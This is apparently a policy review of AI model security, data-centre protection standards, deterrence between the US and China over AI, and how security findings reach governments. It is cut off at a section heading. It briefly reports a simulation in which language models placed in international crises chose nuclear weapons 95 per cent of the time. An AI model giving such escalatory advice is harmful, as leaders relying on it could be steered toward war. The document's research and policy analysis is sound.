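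IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* finds that new data centres are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states, and that security costs less when builders include it from the start. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* identifies gaps in existing standards, including the protection of checkpoints, the portable versions of a model that developers save during a long training run. Monitoring is another gap, because methods that work in an office may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre.

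Official guidance has begun to appear. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft, examines threats to AI data centres and recommends basic measures. NIST (2026) also held a workshop that month, which included talks on SL5 and on a RAND standard for SL3.

A model's security also depends on where its data centre is. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Encryption would protect the weights on a damaged server from theft, but it would not keep the server running.

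### Proposals for reaching SL5

IFP wants the White House to lead a two-to-three-year programme covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and security operations. The government would first pay for small pilot sites that run trained models, then build full SL5 facilities with industry at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these facilities and partnerships with companies would operate them, much as contractors run the American national laboratories.

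The SL5 Task Force is preparing a standard that companies could adopt themselves. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described it as a group of about 40 people that hoped to make SL5 available to American developers within three years. The task force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls and has a target date of 2028 or 2029. It deals first with buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to arrange. The SL5 Task Force (2026) intends for developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

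RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 sites for running finished models, which RAND says could be built today with proven technology. The design relies on data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. The sites would have few connections, fixed software and tightly restricted entry, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

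This does not necessarily contradict RAND's doubts in 2024. The earlier report also covered training, research and sales to the public, which all involve frequent changes and many users. Running a fixed model for a few vetted users is much simpler.

Anthropic's experience supports the same division. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much isolation reduced productivity, and it planned to run models in such environments soon. It had not focused on physical security of the same standard, so this is progress towards only part of SL5.

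Some people doubt SL4 would be enough for the most valuable models. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, points out that SL4 is meant to stop states' routine operations, while a model that greatly speeds up research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. The argument is persuasive if such a model gives a lasting advantage, but weaker if rivals would have their own within a few months.

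### Four ways to govern security

If competition stops companies from protecting models as well as they think necessary, someone else may have to set the rules. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compared four options for governing AI security.

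| Approach | How it would work | Protection | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards | Congress creates a regulator that can inspect, penalise and suspend developers | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet security rules to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | An industry body sets rules, arranges audits and lists who has passed | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
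| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own measures; government shares intelligence, testing and vetting | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has tried any of these regimes on frontier AI, but they are plausible. Only binding standards would cover every high-risk developer and could require defences against attacks by states. Self-regulation is closest to current practice, and Anthropic's retreat from acting alone is evidence that self-regulation is weak.

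Federal purchasing has another drawback, which the ratings don't reflect. A developer that loses interest in government contracts, or quarrels with the Pentagon as Anthropic did, would escape the rules even though its models would be just as dangerous. An advantage of certification is that engineers who know the systems would write the requirements, but the companies with the worst security would have the most reason to stay out.

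Mitch and colleagues let readers choose a level of protection based on how dangerous they think frontier AI will become. The burden on developers also matters, because a rule written for a company with its own data centres could ruin a small one. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to a developer's risk and capacity. One way to do that would be to set binding rules for the few developers of the most capable models and offer voluntary help to the rest.

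### Objections to strict protection

Strict protection is useful during the months shown in the earlier table, before rivals catch up. Delaney and Acharya call the period before release an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders can use a new model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. A theft would cut that period short without anyone knowing. Some critics say strict protection achieves very little because rivals will catch up anyway, and they are right about older models. Once rivals or open-weight developers have caught up, SL4 protection for the weights is mostly wasted money, though customers still need protection from sabotage.

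A related objection is that secrecy gives up the benefits of open weights. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), outsiders can study, adapt and build on open-weight models without a large company's permission. The code-sharing site GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. One estimate attributes about 2.2 per cent of national output in the long run to open-source software, but that figure covers far more than AI, and Özcan and colleagues admit that direct evidence for open-weight models is limited.

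They also stress that licences on released weights are hard to enforce. They propose releasing models in tiers, with more openness where developers can show that the risks are manageable. This is compatible with strong protection, because a developer can guard a model during testing and publish it afterwards. Theft removes that choice and gives the model to one rival in secret, whereas a release gives it to defenders and researchers as well. There is still dispute over how much evidence of safety a developer should need before publishing.

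Security can also slow research. Delaney and Acharya accept that isolated networks could delay development and put off engineers who are used to an open culture. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity. Some wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Security work on buildings can also cause expensive delays. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its life. If the cost is proportional, a three-month delay for extra security work would cost about $125 million.

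In reply, IFP proposes developing the tools now and using them only if models become important enough to national security. This would avoid most of the slowdown, but a six-month rollout would be too slow if a dangerous ability appeared suddenly and the developer's lead was only eight months. Developers would have to decide before training the model, based on a forecast. The case for acting early is strongest for things that are hard to change later, such as the layout of a data centre, and weakest for daily restrictions on researchers, which managers can impose quickly.

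The last objection is that secrecy concentrates power. If the most capable models stay inside a few companies, the public can't see what they do, and executives or officials could use them without much scrutiny. Delaney and Acharya share this worry, although they favour strong security. They want developers to tell the government about their most capable internal models, including how they use and protect them, and CAISI to test models earlier. A company can reveal what a model can do without revealing its weights.

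Strict protection, however, makes outside scrutiny harder, because each additional person with access gives a thief another possible way in. Security rules could also restrain the people in charge. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers should have controls that stop even the chief executive from bypassing the rules on using a model. Mitch and colleagues include whistleblower protection in their design for binding standards. The state-owned facilities that IFP proposes would need similar limits on officials, because guards and isolated networks do not prevent misuse by the people who run the site.

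## Strategic stability: whether AI gives rival states a reason to strike or race

Good defences can stop a state from copying a rival's model, but that state may then consider force instead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they could neither steal their rivals' best models nor disrupt their development. The field's third question is whether AI gives states a reason to attack each other or to race. Researchers have taken most of their ideas about it from nuclear strategy.

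### Two kinds of stability

Nuclear strategists distinguish crisis stability from arms-race stability. Crisis stability means that neither side expects to gain by striking first, even in a tense confrontation. There is arms-race stability when neither side has much reason to build more or better weapons in response to the other's. Rivals can have crisis stability without arms-race stability. The United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, yet neither could attack the other without expecting a devastating reply.

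That expectation rested on a secure second strike, meaning weapons that could survive a surprise attack and hit back, such as missiles on hidden submarines. ScienceBlog's *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*, an account of a 2018 RAND paper, calls this standoff by its common name, mutual assured destruction.

Some of this theory carries over to AI. When one country strengthens itself for protection, another may feel threatened and respond. Strategists call this the security dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) notes that the problem is worst when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. This is the case with a model that finds software flaws, since it helps both defenders and attackers.

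Other parts of the comparison with nuclear weapons fit badly. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most important mental tasks at least as well as people. In it, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has visible facilities and few civilian uses, while military and civilian AI are often identical. AI also has no second strike of its own, since a state can't retaliate with data centres that an enemy has destroyed. The state would have to use other weapons, which for the great powers include nuclear ones.

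### AI and nuclear weapons

In 2018 a RAND working group identified two ways AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). Faster analysis of sensor data could convince a country that an enemy could find and destroy its nuclear forces. Commanders might also launch strikes on the advice of AI assistants working from false information. The researchers thought AI-controlled doomsday machines were unlikely and worried more that AI would encourage people to take terrible risks.

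The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even AGI could make a disarming first strike safe. The attacker would have to destroy almost every enemy weapon at once, using a plan it could never test under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. Perfect missile defence would not remove the danger of retaliation either, because an enemy could smuggle in small nuclear devices or release underwater drones near ports.

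Fearon's conclusion applies to countries that have arranged their nuclear forces well. A country with a few missiles in known places would have more reason to worry. He also accepts that AGI might cause more nuclear arms racing and dangerous changes in how states control their weapons. On his account, AI could therefore damage arms-race stability while leaving crisis stability between the largest nuclear powers mostly intact.

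If neither side knew whether the other had hacked its systems, both might lose confidence in their own forces and hesitate to start a complex operation, which Fearon calls a mild force for peace. The effect would be different if one state could disable its enemy's command systems while keeping its own secure. Fearon doesn't know whether this is realistic, but he recommends backup communications and secure controls even against current technology.

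The Institute for Security and Technology studies how states will integrate advanced AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give orders. Its CATALINK project aims to build a communications system that leaders could still use to talk to one another in a crisis.

A King's College London simulation has attracted more attention than either project. In it, language models placed in international crises chose nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. Singer (2026), discussing the study in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that fear of AI launching weapons has drawn attention away from more realistic threats. The study is a good reason to distrust a model's advice about escalation. It is weaker evidence about the chance of war, because it put models in the leaders' place, while a government is more likely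 to give a human leader an AI-written summary of the warnings. An error in that summary is close to what the RAND group feared in 2018.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state might also attack a rival's AI project long before that project has produced any new weapon. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. If one state seemed about to obtain it alone, they expect that its rivals would sabotage the project, first by interfering with training and, if necessary, by attacking data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt helped lead the national commission on AI.

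The argument assumes that a decisive lead is possible, that rivals can see it coming, that they can sabotage it, and that the threat of sabotage deters states from seeking it. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published objections in March 2025. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr later restated them and proposed an alternative.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the likeliest route to a decisive lead in AI is an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AIs design their successors with almost no human help. A lead of a few months could then grow until nobody could catch up, and the leader could invent weapons faster than others could copy them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether one state could get so far ahead, since China is probably only months behind the United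 States. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn those months into a decisive lead, and that most frontier companies are planning for it.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would give one state supremacy. Scientists would still have to confirm discoveries, and factories would still have to manufacture products. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* similarly argues that AI has effects only as people turn it into applications and adopt them, and that each stage can only go so fast. These objections are stronger against a military lead than against a research lead, because AIs can write and test new code quickly, but a missile defence needs factories, trials and trained crews. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that no state can base its security on the hope that the AI companies are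 wrong, which is a fair point about how a frightened government would reason.

RAND's researchers doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar objection. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spy agencies already routinely watch rivals' technology, that most AI companies have lax security, and that a recursion would probably take months or years. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks, which would leave almost no time to respond.

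Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that more influential figures in China than in America seem sceptical that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese officials could therefore know a great deal about an American project and still misjudge what it would produce.

MAIM also conflicts with strict model protection, because the defences that keep out thieves also keep out rivals who want to check on progress. Delaney observes that people who want MAIM to work should oppose SL5 security. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a parallel with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed open to retaliation. Leaving AI companies open to spies would be riskier, since criminals could use some of the same weaknesses. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that states could eventually rely on data centre inspections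 and checks on chip locations, which would reveal a project's size without giving away its weights.

Frontier training is exposed to sabotage because it needs hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Iran's drone attack on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 showed that such buildings are vulnerable. RAND's researchers object that the whole industry is a far bigger target than a few buildings. They judge that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to do so isn't credible.

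Hendrycks and Khoja say sabotage would start with much milder actions. Delaney lists six steps in rising order of severity: cyberattacks, covert damage to data centres, the assassination of researchers, conventional missile strikes and two kinds of nuclear attack. Threats to take the lowest steps are credible because agencies already take similar ones, but these steps might delay a project by only weeks. The highest steps could stop a project for years, but threats to take them are hard to believe. MAIM therefore depends most on the middle steps, which states have little experience of taking against a nuclear-armed rival.

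RAND's researchers argue that the threat of sabotage might not deter at all. A state that gives up its programme loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer with the more modest and more convincing claim that sabotage could still slow a determined rival, steer it away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on defences.

The threat is harder to use without a clear threshold. A nuclear launch is a definite event, but a state could expand its AI research a little each month without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose full automation of AI research as one line, and argue that vague lines can work too. For example, Washington has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring nuclear retaliation, yet no country has brought down the American power grid by hacking. They add that a first,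 limited act of sabotage could itself show a rival that it had gone too far.

This last point is hard to reconcile with their claim that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. Fear of anonymous sabotage might make a state cautious, but the victim can't learn from an anonymous attack whose line it has crossed or what it must do to avoid another.

RAND's most serious objection is that MAIM could lead to escalation. If superintelligence would protect its owner from attack, each state has a reason to hurry and hide its work, and its rival has a reason to attack early. The researchers warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could carry out a successful first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on attacking first, and compare it with American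 efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say a race would be dangerous anyway, and that agreed steps of escalation and regular talks would make it less so. MAIM did not create the danger, as they say, but a declared policy of sabotage could increase it if talks failed, because each side would already have prepared to attack.

Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would carry out enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance of the whole sequence. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent. These estimates are one researcher's judgement, but they show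 that a sequence can be unlikely overall even when each step is plausible.

### When a state would strike

Suppose a state would lose 100 units of whatever it values if a rival gained a decisive lead. A strike that prevented this would cost 40, counting retaliation and the risk of a wider war. The state strikes if

chance of the rival's decisive lead × loss > cost of striking.

The state waits if the chance is 30 per cent, because the expected loss is 30, and strikes if it is 50 per cent, because the expected loss is 50. The threshold is 40 per cent. If the true chance is 30 per cent but the state's analysts report 50, it starts a war that better intelligence would have prevented, even if nothing about the rival's project has changed.

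A state has more reason to strike if it also fears that its rival, out of fear, will strike first. Suppose the state still puts the chance of a decisive lead at 30 per cent, but also sees a 20 per cent chance that the rival will attack first and do 60 units of damage. The expected damage from waiting is now 30 + 12 = 42, more than the 40 from striking, so the state strikes if it thinks doing so would remove both dangers. RAND's researchers described this as a hair trigger, and it is a failure of crisis stability.

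In his paper for the 2025 collection, Mueller groups the ways to prevent such an attack into three strategies that each change a different part of the would-be attacker's calculation: protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance.

| Change to the example, with the chance at 50 per cent | Expected loss that a strike would prevent | Cost of striking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40 | Strike |
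| Protection means only 60 per cent of strikes would work | 30 | 40 | Wait |
| Threats of retaliation raise the cost to 60 | 50 | 60 | Wait |
| Reassurance reduces the feared loss to 60 | 30 | 40 | Wait |

Cheap attacks are much harder to prevent. A cyberattack that cost 2 and had a one-in-ten chance of working would be worth trying even at an estimated 30 per cent, because it would prevent an expected loss of 3. Mueller makes the same point in general terms, and adds that threats of retaliation don't deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. He therefore considers the ability to identify attackers clearly worth having, and unlike most military preparations, it wouldn't threaten anyone.

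The strategies can conflict. A state can't make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion, but it also gives the rival more to attack with.

The calculation ignores, among other things, that leaders can often wait for better information and that nobody can measure the loss in advance. Mueller also thinks major wars usually begin when clever leaders with fairly good information make bad decisions, so better intelligence would not prevent all of them. But he notes that leaders rarely take large risks knowingly, and that wars between states have been rare in the past 80 years. He thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than how fast it is advancing, and he advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military power in front of an insecure rival. However, AI companies influence these beliefs more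 than governments do, and exaggeration helps the companies attract investment.

Specialists disagree about whether a faster race would make these mistakes more or less likely. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which states can't judge each other's progress, so a fast and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage says that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as models improve. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open as well as fast, but a race gives each side a reason for secrecy.

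### Racing and sabotage as games

Game theory extends the strike calculation by including the rival's choices. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the United States and China as players in a series of games. The first is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, though both would do better if they both cooperated than if neither did. In Root's version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage.

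Root then adds "wonder weapons" that follow from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds, and the possibility of striking first. Each addition makes the competition less stable. Repeated rounds often help players cooperate because cheating can be punished later, but a country that expects a breakthrough to end the contest has less reason to fear that punishment. Cooperation becomes possible only in the last version, where both countries also face growing dangers from misuse, from AI that doesn't follow its makers' intentions, and from the spread of AGI to others. These dangers can give them a shared interest in preventing that spread.

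Abraham and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a simpler game. Two identical countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster pace with less attention to risk, without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one of them develops AGI. If the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived danger, both are likely to accelerate. If the perceived danger is greater, they may still accelerate, but an agreement not to accelerate becomes more stable.

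An invented example shows why. Two countries are racing to build AGI. The winner gets a payoff of 100 and the loser gets 40. Each has an even chance of winning if both go at the same pace, but a country that accelerates alone wins nine times in ten. If the winner has accelerated, its AGI is riskier, which lowers both countries' payoffs.

| Choices | Average result if the risk costs 20 | Average result if the risk costs 60 |
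|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates | 76 for that country, 28 for the other | 40 for that country, −8 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 10 each |

When the risk lowers payoffs by 20, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 70. When the risk lowers payoffs by 60, a country that trusts its rival to keep to the normal pace does better by doing the same. But if it expects the rival to accelerate, it still does better by accelerating too, which gives it 10 instead of −8. Persuading both governments that the risk is serious would therefore make an agreement possible, and inspections could help them trust each other to keep it.

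These models can show which beliefs lead to which choices, but not how likely those choices are, because the researchers choose the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same information and that governments control the pace of work, though in the United States private companies make many of the key decisions. If one side knew much more than the other, the intelligence errors in the strike calculation would matter again.

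### The Day After AGI exercises

Exercises let researchers watch people argue about such choices. RAND's Day After AGI exercises put participants in an American crisis meeting. Their staffs present options, another person plays the National Security Advisor, and the group recommends a course of action to the President. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots.

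The exercise has two turns. In the first, participants learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

Participants often recommended investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies sensitive or even classified data. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. Their more serious disagreements came from different beliefs about AGI. Those who thought the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow China's. Those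 who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

These results are consistent with the strike calculation, in which a larger feared loss justifies a riskier response. But six runs of one scenario can't establish how often a real government would choose each option. Participants also had nothing at stake, and because they advised only the American side, the exercises are not evidence of what Chinese leaders would do. The exercises are more useful for identifying what a government would need to know in a crisis, and the participants' demand for technical expertise is persuasive evidence on that point. In August 2026, RAND also published first observations from Camp(ai)gn, a wargame about AI in a conflict between the United States and China.

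### Alternatives to threatening sabotage

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy for the United States to survive the transition to AGI however it unfolds, rather than to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient to attack and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy again draws on the Cold War, when both superpowers became safer once their forces could survive a first strike.

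Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, adds a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also watch the other closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Mazarr admits that promises alone would achieve little because the two governments trust each other so little. His proposal therefore relies mainly on resilience, including better protection for power grids and plans for operating when systems fail.

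Both strategies make a strike less likely to succeed and threaten no one, so they should help whether or not a decisive lead is possible. Their main drawback is cost. Mueller points out that a state pays for most protection in advance, and that leaving a few weak points may waste the rest of that protection. Private companies may also resist measures that slow them down.

Other researchers think that talk of a race to AGI misdescribes the competition. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) calls it a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) also argues that AI has no clear endpoint like a first nuclear test or a moon landing. Jackson's work for RAND on coping with AI accidents supports this view. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts also see a gradual contest in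 which widespread use matters as much as having the best model.

If both governments believe this, neither has much reason to strike, because neither expects the other to gain a decisive lead soon. But that stability depends on how firmly they hold the belief, which would offer little protection if automated research suddenly produced the kind of lead that Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

| Approach | How it would prevent a strike | When it works best | Main weakness |
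|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | The threat of sabotage discourages a bid for dominance | Rivals can see and judge each other's progress | Errors could start a war |
| AGI Rideout | An attack would achieve little | Government and companies prepare early | High cost in advance |
| Competition in diffusion | No single breakthrough seems worth a war | Progress is gradual | Little help after a sudden breakthrough |
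| Negotiated limits | Each side can check what the other is doing | Both fear the same dangers | Inspectors may learn secrets |

Negotiated limits range from joint statements to binding treaties. Brookings separates measures that would make an AI-related military crisis less likely from those that would protect civilians if one happened. Vaynman and Volpe think a traditional arms control treaty would fail, because inspectors who could tell military AI from civilian AI would also see military and commercial secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would mark military systems, for example with distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to markets. But a state planning a surprise would have a strong reason to leave its most important system unmarked, so the cartel would still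 need some inspections.

An agreement against terrorism may be easier to reach than one on military AI. Fearon compares it with nuclear non-proliferation, which Washington and Moscow supported together because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The United States and China could similarly cooperate to keep AI-designed pathogens away from small groups. Checking compliance would be harder than with nuclear material, since the same biology also produces medicines. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader reason to cooperate, arguing that people will get AI's benefits only if competing powers keep enough stability among themselves to build institutions in which humans retain real control.

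RAND's work still includes the aim of staying ahead. On 15 September 2026 it published *Artificial Superintelligence: U.S. Strategy for an Uncertain Future*, which RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* introduces with the question of how the United States can secure a geopolitical advantage while coping with deep uncertainty. These two aims can conflict because, as Mueller warns, a country that races hard will find it more difficult to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear.

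## How findings reach governments and companies

The centres can test models and propose strategies, but officials and companies decide how to respond. Findings reach them through testing agreements, testimony to legislators, memos and experts who change jobs. Some organisations also want a go-between to pass findings on.

### Three reasons for a go-between

The Frontier Security Institute's draft website of May 2026 gave three reasons why a clearinghouse was needed, and the institute considered each sufficient on its own. It argued that competition (antitrust) law keeps AI companies from exchanging findings directly, that companies can't speak publicly about competitors' abilities or about threats their own systems reveal, and that government lacks the technical depth and contracting speed to keep up.

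**Competition law.** Another page of the draft, Frontier Security Institute's *Frequently asked*, describes the companies as ones that "cannot legally share with one another". That is too strong, because six of them already share. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make up the Frontier Model Forum, and all its members had signed a sharing agreement by March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

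- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and corrupted training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them;
- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

Before the agreement, the Forum had tried smaller exchanges. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have since shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, while complying with antitrust law. This is the Forum's own account, and it does not name a flaw that anyone fixed as a result. Still, six large companies with cautious lawyers are unlikely to have signed an agreement to do something plainly illegal.

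A narrower version of the argument, that antitrust uncertainty makes companies cautious about working together, holds up better. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains that antitrust risk depends on the facts of each case, so a company's lawyers can't give its researchers blanket permission to call their counterparts at other companies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

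ProMarket notes that a company can ask the Justice Department for a formal view of a planned collaboration, and argues for involving regulators so that an alliance against AI threats does not become a front for an illegal cartel. But the department's answer often takes months, according to Just Security, and companies need to respond to a newly discovered jailbreak sooner than that.

A go-between could pass on a description of a jailbreak without naming the company, but the Forum can already circulate jailbreaks among its members. Neither could arrange a joint delay without legal risk. If several companies agreed to hold back their new models so that Chinese developers could not distil whichever came out first, a court might rule that they had illegally restricted supply. American courts can also treat a deal made through a go-between as one made directly between the competitors.

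To address this, Burnham (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, suggests clarifying the law through a new opinion from the Justice Department and the FTC and an amendment to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The two agencies said in 2014 that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, but their statement could not protect companies from private lawsuits or state law. Congress passed the 2015 act to provide that protection, but the act doesn't cover the newer AI risks.

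The Forum has few members, and neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up is among them. A go-between could therefore be more useful for reaching companies outside the Forum. However, the Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier companies, so it may reach them itself.

Companies readily disclose some threats. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published information about Chinese distillation campaigns, and Anthropic itself announced Mythos's hacking ability. Companies have more reason to keep quiet about one another. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a jailbreak report from Amazon apparently prompted the government's June order against Anthropic's Fable 5. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, whose agreement covers jailbreaks, so they had a private channel for this kind of problem.

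After that episode, a company might well hesitate before telling officials about a weakness in its own model. A go-between that removes names could make it more willing to report the weakness. But there are so few frontier developers that officials could often guess which one was involved, and in an emergency they would need to know which model had the flaw. In his testimony, Meserole asked instead for clear rules on when agencies might have to disclose what companies voluntarily tell them. Such rules would protect the companies without hiding the source from the officials who need it.

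**Technical staff.** The shortage of experts in government is the best supported of the three reasons. CNAS (2025) found technical expertise concentrated in a handful of companies and expected voluntary sharing to become less adequate as those companies had more to lose from openness. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* blames federal hiring rules that make it hard for the Commerce Department to recruit top specialists quickly. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the department's own evaluator, CAISI, "tiny". CAISI had no permanent leader in November.

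A go-between may not solve government's shortage of technical expertise. The Frontier Security Institute's leaders, mostly former officials, know what government needs better than they know how developers train models. The institute's planned week-long course could help officials ask better questions, but it would not turn them into evaluators. Britain dealt with the same shortage by hiring technical experts into AISI.

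The companies, for their part, lack expertise in national security. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, warns that knowledge of how hostile groups seek to use AI will remain highly classified. Former officials with security clearances could explain to a company what kind of threat to expect, but only the agencies can decide to release the details. Hersman therefore proposes a centre where government and companies would routinely combine threat information. She argues that without one, the two sides had to improvise the rules in June.

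### Routes that already exist

Testing agreements give the government its most direct view of new models. CAISI announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that CAISI can test these three companies' models in classified settings. CAISI also studies versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, which show what a model could do for someone who had bypassed them.

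By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. That is a lot for such a small body, which suggests that good access can partly make up for a shortage of staff, although the count doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were or what anyone did with the results.

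The agreements are voluntary, and the five developers do not include Meta or Amazon. IAPS noted that the agreements appear to cover only models that a company intends to release, although companies often use their most capable models internally first.

Legislators hear testimony in public, so anyone can check it. On 4 June 2026 Meserole told a House subcommittee that the hacking ability of the newest models should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025 researchers had forecast that the best models would score 87 per cent on a difficult software-engineering test by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80 per cent at the start of 2026, and Mythos then scored 93. The forecast was public, so neither antitrust law nor fear of publicity had kept it from policymakers, but they had largely ignored it. A go-between might help if officials trusted it and read what it sent, but the Frontier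 Model Forum argued that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new institutions.

Memos such as the IAPS proposals can give officials a ready-made list of actions, but publishing a memo doesn't show that anyone in power has read it. Former officials get a hearing more easily. David Sacks had already left his post as the White House's AI adviser when he helped stop an executive order on AI in May 2026, and he took part by telephone in the meeting that revived it.

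### What Executive Order 14409 requires

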